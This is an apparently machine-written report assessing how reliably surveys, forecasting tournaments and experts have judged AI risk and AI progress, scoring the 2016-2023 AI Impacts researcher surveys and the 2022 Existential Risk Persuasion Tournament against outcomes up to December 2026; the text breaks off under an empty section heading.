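# Which Institutions Have Judged AI Risk Reliably

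## What makes a judgment about AI risk reliable

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, because people use it to cause damage or because it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Many institutions now publish judgments about how large this risk is, how soon dangerous systems will arrive and what those systems will be able to do. These judgments often conflict, but governments and companies act on them.

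The institutions work in different ways. Survey teams send questionnaires to AI researchers and report the median answer. Forecasting tournaments give chosen participants a fixed list of questions to argue over, then score the probabilities they submit. Expert panels regularly ask the same specialists new questions. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets let almost anyone enter a probability or bet money on an outcome, and combine the entries into one figure. Independent researchers project measured trends a year or more ahead. Think tanks build models and write scenarios of how AI might develop. Government assessors compile scientific evidence into reports for officials. AI companies test their own models and announce how dangerous they found them.

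### Deep uncertainty

An old distinction in economics explains part of the disagreement. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A life insurer with a century of death records faces risk, while an investor in a new industry faces uncertainty. Decision theorists adopted these terms in the 1950s, as Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel recount in *Deep Uncertainty*, and researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, later developed the idea further. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system interact, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes.

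AI risk meets all of these conditions. Specialists disagree about whether today's methods can produce a machine with general human ability, so they use different models of the future and reach very different probabilities. People who agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a small cut in the chance of disaster. Walker and colleagues point out that learning about a complex process can reveal uncertainties nobody had noticed, so more research may not settle these disagreements.

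Some judgments about AI risk are more reliable than others, because the uncertainty varies from question to question. People can check whether a model passed a certain exam by a certain date, but they cannot agree on the probability that AI will end civilisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) grades the signals that people use to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work at human level. It rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust, and specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic impact as weak. Although the grades measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it has predicted anything correctly, they do show that the strength of the evidence varies widely.

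A judgment can also be faulted before anyone knows the outcome if its parts contradict each other. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63.4%. People who add up the yearly figures get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Both answers contradict the 1% yearly figure.

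### From capability to catastrophe

A path from AI to disaster has several links. A model must first have a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Then somebody who means harm must get access to it and misuse it, or the model must malfunction somewhere that matters. The misuse or malfunction has to cause real harm, for instance by shutting down a hospital, in spite of the defences in its way. And the harm has to spread or repeat until it amounts to a catastrophe, with deaths or breakdown on a scale that a society cannot absorb. For any one path the probabilities multiply:

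P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(misuse or malfunction, given the capability) × P(harm, given both) × P(catastrophe, given all three)

People who agree about the capability can still disagree widely about the overall risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people both give the capability a 90% chance, but one puts the later links at 50%, 50% and 10% and the other puts them at 10%, 10% and 1%. Multiplying these chances gives 2.25% for the first person and 0.009% for the second, which is 250 times lower. No amount of evidence about the capability will settle their dispute, because they disagree only about the later links.

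People also talk past each other when they forecast different stages of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the existence of a capability, its use in products, and its effects on society. They note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The lags between these stages are hard to guess from history. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

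Capability has produced more resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions whose outcomes are known, than any other link. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; in 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Anyone who had published a forecast for 2023 could check it against that score. But a benchmark score does not always reflect ability. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing MMLU answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included parts of the test.

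Some questions about access and misuse also resolve. Observers can check whether a company has released a model and whether it has announced that the model reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The company's revenue gives a rough idea of how widely people use its products. Investigators can count only the attacks that come to light. Questions about harm are harder to resolve because somebody has to decide how much of the damage would have happened without AI. No catastrophe has happened, so the only resolved questions about catastrophe are those whose deadline passed without one.

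### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But where it rains on 30% of days, someone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning, which doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A useful forecaster also discriminates, giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not.

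The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Many tournaments report twice this figure (Aldous 2021, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*), so two published scores may not be on the same scale.

Suppose four of five events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 90% chance has an error of 0.1 on the four that happened and 0.9 on the one that didn't. The squared errors are 0.01 for each of the four and 0.81 for the fifth, for an average of 0.17. A forecaster who gave each event a 60% chance has squared errors of 0.16 for each of the four and 0.36 for the fifth, for an average of 0.20. The bolder forecaster has the lower, and therefore better, score, but the order would have reversed if only three events had happened.

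| Events that happen, out of five | Always 90% | Always 60% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Suppose one forecaster gives each of five events a 60% chance and another gives each a 90% chance. If each event really has a 60% chance, independently of the others, the first forecaster is exactly right. Yet four or five of the events would happen about 34% of the time, and the second forecaster would then score better. Over a hundred such events, the second forecaster would score better less than once in a thousand tries.

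Rival forecasters seldom differ by thirty points, though, and smaller differences take far more questions to detect. Aldous simulated pairs in which one forecaster typically missed the true probability by 10 percentage points and the other by 15. After 100 questions, the more accurate forecaster had the better score only about three times in four. When he simulated 300 contestants with typical errors from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often around the hundredth best. His contestants erred independently, unlike real people who read the same news, and the effect weakened when he left out the near-perfect forecasters. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study from the forecasting platform Metaculus, similarly found that a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average still beat a perfect one in about a quarter of 50-question contests. Comparing forecasters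 on AI questions is harder than in these simulations because the outcomes are correlated. If progress exceeds expectations in some year, it will probably do so on a dozen benchmarks at once, and a dozen resolved questions then provide only as much information as a few independent ones.

A score also needs a baseline. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge, so beating it proves little. Harder baselines to beat are the base rate, meaning how often such events have happened before, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change. The baseline has to be one that people could have used in advance. In the example, always answering 80% would have scored 0.16 and beaten both forecasters, but people could have known to choose 80% only after seeing the outcomes. Comparisons are fair only on the same questions, because even a good forecaster scores worse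 on questions that are close to coin-tosses than on ones with nearly certain answers.

Scoring is least useful for forecasts of rare disasters. If the deadline passes without a disaster, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001. Their scores are almost the same, even though their estimates of the danger differ tenfold.

### When expertise earns trust

Many statements about AI danger come with no scored record, so readers rely on the standing of whoever made them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) examines when it is reasonable to trust expert intuition. It came out of a long collaboration between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career exposing errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They largely agreed that intuition deserves trust where the environment is regular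 enough to offer valid cues and people have had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse, and nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do poorly by comparison.

Confidence doesn't show that a judgment is reliable, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Feedback can also mislead. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" retells the story of a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues and spread the disease with his unwashed hands, so his predictions came true. Expertise is also uneven, or "fractionated" in the paper's term. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud.

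The largest trial of expert forecasting was in politics. Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts (Long Now Foundation, 2007) and followed them for almost twenty years. Participants divided probability among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book about the project, reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-third probability. The experts did no better inside their own field than outside it, and they lost to simple algorithms that projected the recent past forward. Formal statistical models beat everyone, according to Cato Unbound. The experts did easily outdo the undergraduates who stood in for the general public, so the popular summary that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees goes too far, and Tetlock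 and colleagues reject it.

Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. Tetlock found that "foxes," who piece together many partial ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs," who fit everything to one big idea. When a result surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19% as far.

Long-term political forecasting now looks possible on some questions, although Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results to mean that it was impossible. Tetlock had also asked, in 1988 and 1997, which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 which borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues' *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not, on a scale where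 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, specialists had no consistent edge and accuracy dropped from 0.86 to 0.75. The likely reason is that a nuclear programme depends on a few definite conditions, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. The evidence is thin, because only three of the countries went nuclear and the specialists had given Iran, which did not, a 52% chance.

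Some AI questions come fairly close to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe. Engineers find out soon after a training run whether the model improved as they expected, and the relation between computing power and performance has been regular enough to learn from. People who attack a model's safeguards see at once whether a trick worked. People get much poorer practice at judging misuse, because successful offenders hide and most plans fail unseen, and they get none at judging catastrophe. Understanding how neural networks learn does not give a researcher practice at predicting what criminals, armies or regulators will do. Superforecasters, who earned top accuracy scores in earlier tournaments, usually know forecasting but not AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of knowledge counts for more. The nuclear result gives some reason to listen to specialists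 where a harm requires a definite series of hard steps, as building a biological weapon might, but this is an analogy that nobody has tested against outcomes.

### Four tests

Four tests follow, and they apply to a survey as much as to a company's safety report.

We can assess whether a judgment was reliable only if its claim can be checked. Tetlock and colleagues test a question by imagining that they hand it to a clairvoyant. If she would have to ask what a term means, the question is too vague. They admit that their own phrase about declared nuclear powers caused trouble. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and that checking even precise ones may depend on information that is secret or no longer available. "A model will score above 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025" is specific enough to check, but "AI will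 soon pose severe risks" is not.

A reliable judgment about AI risk should beat a simple baseline, which expert judgment often fails to do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgment with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, while the rest showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency, but rules can fail when conditions change, and conditions in AI often change.

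The reliability of a judgment depends partly on what the institution gains from making it. Specialists have a career interest in dangers that make their own field look important, and an AI company can profit from calling a model powerful as well as from calling it safe. Such an interest does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to expect errors in one direction and to ask who else has checked. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's result.

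One test of an institution's judgment is how quickly it corrected itself. This test requires a dated record because memory is unreliable. Many of the experts Tetlock studied later believed they had given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Others said that they had nearly been right, or that theirs was the right mistake to make. The test works even for catastrophe, where scores are useless, because we can observe whether the earlier steps towards it happen. If forecasters gave catastrophe a 5% chance when they thought a dangerous capability was unlikely, and still say 5% once the capability exists, they should explain which later step has become less likely.

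## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked nearly the same questions each time, so the answers show how opinion in the field changed as AI improved. It also asked when AI would be able to do dozens of specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and enough time has passed to check many of those forecasts.

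### The respondents and their dates

In 2016 the team wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 authors replied (21%). In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and received 738 replies (17%). For 2023 the team added four venues and offered each participant $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%) and describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers up to then.

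About five in six people ignored the invitation, so those who replied might hold unusual views. The team kept the invitations vague to limit this bias, and looked up public data on people who had not answered. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average author, but neither citations nor years in the field significantly affected when respondents expected human-level AI. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about that timing, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question closely.

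The main question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date, often loosely called the median, is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

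| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the six years to 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, pointed out that the wait had shortened from 45 years to 37, but most of that was the passing of time. Consistent forecasters would keep the same date if nothing had surprised them. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. By contrast, the researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI stayed at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

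A separate team's 2019 survey also suggests that the forecast date hardly responded to anything. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used an easier definition than the 2016 survey, requiring only that machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should arrive sooner, but the 296 respondents gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers recalculated by the same method. The team also put the original question again to 49 people from the 2016 survey, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the shift could be chance, but it is no evidence that these researchers foresaw the advances of the next few years.

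### Every task and every job

AI Impacts asked some participants, chosen at random, about jobs instead of tasks. They estimated when full automation of labor would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the 50% date for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, and the gap had been wider in the earlier surveys. This gap is surprising because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly.

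Nobody knows why the answers to the two questions differ. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) discuss several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the jobs question had to start by estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation look slower. Some people may also have imagined companies replacing their staff, although they were instructed to consider only whether it was feasible. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

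Forecasts for individual jobs also conflict with the HLMI forecast. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Europe put the automation of AI research 80 years away, those who had studied in Asia 109 years and those who had studied in North America 124. The survey's forecast for HLMI was 45 years, even though HLMI would have to include AI research.

We can tell without waiting to see what happens that 2047 and 2116 cannot both be good estimates, unless the questions mean very different things. The surveys give little reason to prefer the earlier date. People who quote 2047 without 2116 are choosing one of two answers that the same population gave to nearly the same question.

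### The 2016 milestones, scored in 2023

The 2016 survey included 32 narrower tasks. Respondents estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each task went to a random subset of respondents, in some cases as few as 24 people.

Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts six and a half years later. Because the definition allows a lab up to a year of work, he used what the researchers had expected at five and a half years. He took the median answers to the version of the question that asked for the years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and judged whether anyone had publicly done each task. By his count, 10 tasks had been done, and the forecasts implied about 9. Some verdicts were close calls, and he put the true number between 7 and 15.

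The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Levermore then tested whether the researchers had leaned towards optimism or pessimism by shifting all their dates. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Even shifts of 1.2 times in either direction made it worse.

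So the researchers got the overall pace about right, but it is less certain whether they could tell which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, which suggests some knowledge of the order, although he tried only one shuffle. But AI had succeeded at 10 of the 32 tasks, or 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known to choose that figure in 2016. Levermore also hurt the researchers' score by rounding most of their probabilities down instead of estimating the value at five and a half years. He roughly estimated that the shortcuts in his method worsened their score by 5 to 10%. AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

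### What the 2022 respondents missed

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 2016 forecasts and was at first just as impressed. He found that AI had achieved six tasks before the researchers' 50% date, while six others had come after it or were overdue. The panel had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right.

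He based his objection on the 2022 survey, which repeated the 32 tasks. Nine had been achieved by the time he wrote, all earlier than the respondents had expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Alexander was probably too generous to the respondents, because his table for 2022 lists speech transcription and making video from a new angle as not yet done, while his table for 2016 counts both as done.

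AI had already done some of these tasks when the researchers answered. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, four years after it had done so. A respondent might reasonably assume that a survey would not ask about a task AI had already done, and so read the question as harder than it was.

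ChatGPT provides a fairer test. It came out a few months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five milestones no system had met before. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which respondents expected AI to master tasks and the actual order. The task they expected soonest was beating the best human players at the phone game Angry Birds. The 2016 panel had given that a 90% chance by 2022, but it still hadn't happened.

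He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, and would choose about the same number in any year. Researchers with fixed beliefs about dates would have given the same dates in 2022 as in 2016, while people who always give the same number of years would have given dates six years later. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. If he is right, the 2016 panel deserves less credit than its score suggests, because a panel that always puts medium-hard tasks five to ten years away will look accurate if it happens to be surveyed five to ten years before a breakthrough.

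### The milestones after ten years

Levermore's assessments end in February 2023, when most of the forecasts still had years left. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. He had already counted six of those 15 as met. The table adds an informal tally, compiled for this report from public results up to December 2026, of the other nine and of the two mathematical tasks on which the researchers' forecasts were furthest off.

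| Task | Median in 2016 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 10 years | Met (Levermore) |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 10 years | Met (Levermore) |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 years | Met (Levermore) |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 years | Met (Levermore) |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 10 years | Met (Levermore) |
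| Explain its moves in a game | 10 years | Met (Levermore) |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 years | Probably met |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 10 years | Probably met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 years | Doubtful |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 years | Doubtful |
| Imitate a new Taylor Swift song | 10 years | Doubtful |
| Match a novice at any new computer game within ten minutes | 10 years | Doubtful |
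| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 years | Doubtful |
| Translate a language learned from subtitled films | 10 years | Doubtful |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 years | Not shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 years | Met |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years | Met for proofs, doubtful for choosing the theorems |

The Atari verdict differs from Levermore's. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. The survey question covered "all Atari games", and there are many more than 57, so a strict judge could still decide that the milestone had not been met. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor covered Beijing's half-marathon course in a little over 50 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance. The survey question was about 5 kilometres, but a robot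 that can hold such a pace for 21 kilometres should manage 5.

For several of the doubtful tasks, people rarely run the required test. Synthetic voices fool ordinary listeners, but the survey required an expert listener, and the Taylor Swift task also called for experienced ones. "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped a Billboard chart of country downloads in November 2025, but topping a small sales chart is much easier than reaching the Top 40. Software has recovered equations of motion from recorded data since Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), while the survey's task required it to explore a virtual world and run its own experiments.

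New computer games are the hardest case to call. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something about as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test built from small unfamiliar games. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But the survey asked about any computer game, including difficult ones.

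If the ten-year medians were accurate, seven or eight of the fifteen tasks should be feasible by now. Eight are met or probably met, and a generous judge could count fourteen. The definition of "feasible" supports the higher count, because a task that a lab first manages before the middle of 2027 would still count as feasible at ten years. The researchers' ten-year forecasts were therefore about right or somewhat underestimated the pace of progress.

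The 2016 panel's median forecast for AI matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, was 2051, and the panel gave a 10% chance of success by 2031. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best human entrant had scored 90.

The survey's median forecast for theorems was 2066, with a 10% chance by 2026. AI had to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, and also come up with them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core of a major result in computer science with no human input. These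 results meet the proof requirement. It is less clear whether AI also picks its own theorems well enough, since the famous results answer questions that people had posed.

### Why the researchers missed

Fifteen very different tasks, from a street race to a Python program, had the same median forecast of ten years. In Grace and colleagues' averaged curves, which also include the other form of the question, those tasks still fall between about 8 and 15 years. Researchers seem to have used ten years as a round number for "hard, but people are working on it". This habit caused little error while the true answers lay between five and fifteen years, but it did not help them foresee that AI would succeed at mathematics so much sooner than the 35 or 50 years they forecast.

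Expertise in AI seems to have helped researchers' forecasts less than one might hope. The most experienced and most cited researchers answered no differently from the rest, though they should have if knowing more about the field led people to a better date. Where people had studied mattered far more. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, these researchers get quick feedback on their experiments but none on their ten-year forecasts. Grace and colleagues similarly describe their 2023 sample as experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

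Opinions that people form on the spot are easily swayed by wording. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, though the two forms are logically equivalent. Wording also affected forecasts for single tasks. In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of producing a Top 40 song within 10 years when asked for the year, but a 27.5% chance when asked for the probability. The 17-year gap for HLMI is larger than the 13-year drop in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop is still more trustworthy than the date in either survey, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings and the drop also appeared when the team compared one wording alone.

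Even the changes in the forecasts came slowly. Six years passed between the first two surveys, so in 2021 the latest figure from AI Impacts predated modern language models. The journal paper on the 2023 survey appeared in October 2025, two years after the researchers had answered. The 2023 correction moved HLMI 13 years closer, but the forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues reported a forecast of 22 years until AI could prove publishable theorems, but AI was proving them three years later.

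## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debate threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, was one of the organisers. The XPT offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasion. By contrast, the researchers who filled in AI Impacts' questionnaires worked alone and weren't paid for being right, and few had thought much about the question.

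Other researchers now build on the results. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the danger of biological catastrophe, but warns that they may be wrong. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) point out in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his conclusions depended heavily on which half of the participants he believed. So it matters whether the superforecasters or the experts have turned out to be more accurate.

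### Four months of argument

About 500 people applied. Analysts used the applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and chose more specialists in AI than in climate because more of the questions concerned AI. Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a convenience sample and did not represent experts in general. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes a passage stating that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI. Selection may also have had the opposite effect, because three superforecasters turned Karger down, thinking the experts were simply wrong about these risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part.

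Each participant first made forecasts alone. In the second stage, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and they wrote more than five million words.

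The organisers had spent about six months defining their terms, and their definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long. Every participant forecast the existential risks, with deadlines as late as 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

For the shorter-run questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule (the Brier score is one example), under which people do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

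A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate participants today, so on the longest questions they gave their own view without any reward, then earned money by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this idea on 1,500 members of the public. People paid to match superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid to match the truth, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But that experiment used short-run questions, so it cannot show that the method works for questions about the end of the century.

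Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other, but neither group materially changed the other's views. It is unclear whether the debates improved the short-run forecasts, because too few people answered those questions both early and late. Karger calls this a flaw in the project. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

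Participants gave some practical reasons for the failure. One remembered spending 90 minutes on a single first forecast and waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability.

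### The AI questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute counts. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and some other measures of AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The penalty columns show the Brier score for each published probability, treating each result as an event that happened.

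| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given them a 24.6% chance.

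For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' penalty is (1 − 0.023)<sup>2</sup> = 0.955 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)<sup>2</sup> = 0.835. The experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their penalty is only an eighth lower because both forecasts were far from 100%. A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.25. A logarithmic score takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It separates the two groups more clearly, at 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts, though both are still bad scores.

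The benchmark figures need a more generous reading because participants were forecasting a score, not a yes or no. Each percentage is presumably the chance they gave to a result at least as high as the real one, so someone whose median estimate was exactly right would have given it 50%. The experts were nearly right about QuALITY and made ordinary underestimates on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters gave 7% and 9%, so those results were near the highest they had thought plausible.

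### How the groups tied

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared several groups of participants, scoring experts on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th.

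The AI questions were too few to decide the result. The superforecasters' penalties in the table add up to 0.94 more than the experts'. To make up the difference, the superforecasters needed to beat the experts by an average of less than 0.03 on the other 34 questions. A group gains that much by forecasting 5% instead of 18% for an event that doesn't happen, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The institute used a different scoring method, so this calculation only illustrates how easily a lead on four questions can disappear.

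The superforecasters were also closer than the experts on two climate technology questions, though both groups were far too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

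The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Part of the experts' lead on AI may therefore come from specialists' general optimism about their own technology, which happened to be right in this case. Thirty-eight questions are too few to separate the effect of optimism from that of knowledge.

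### Losing to simple rules

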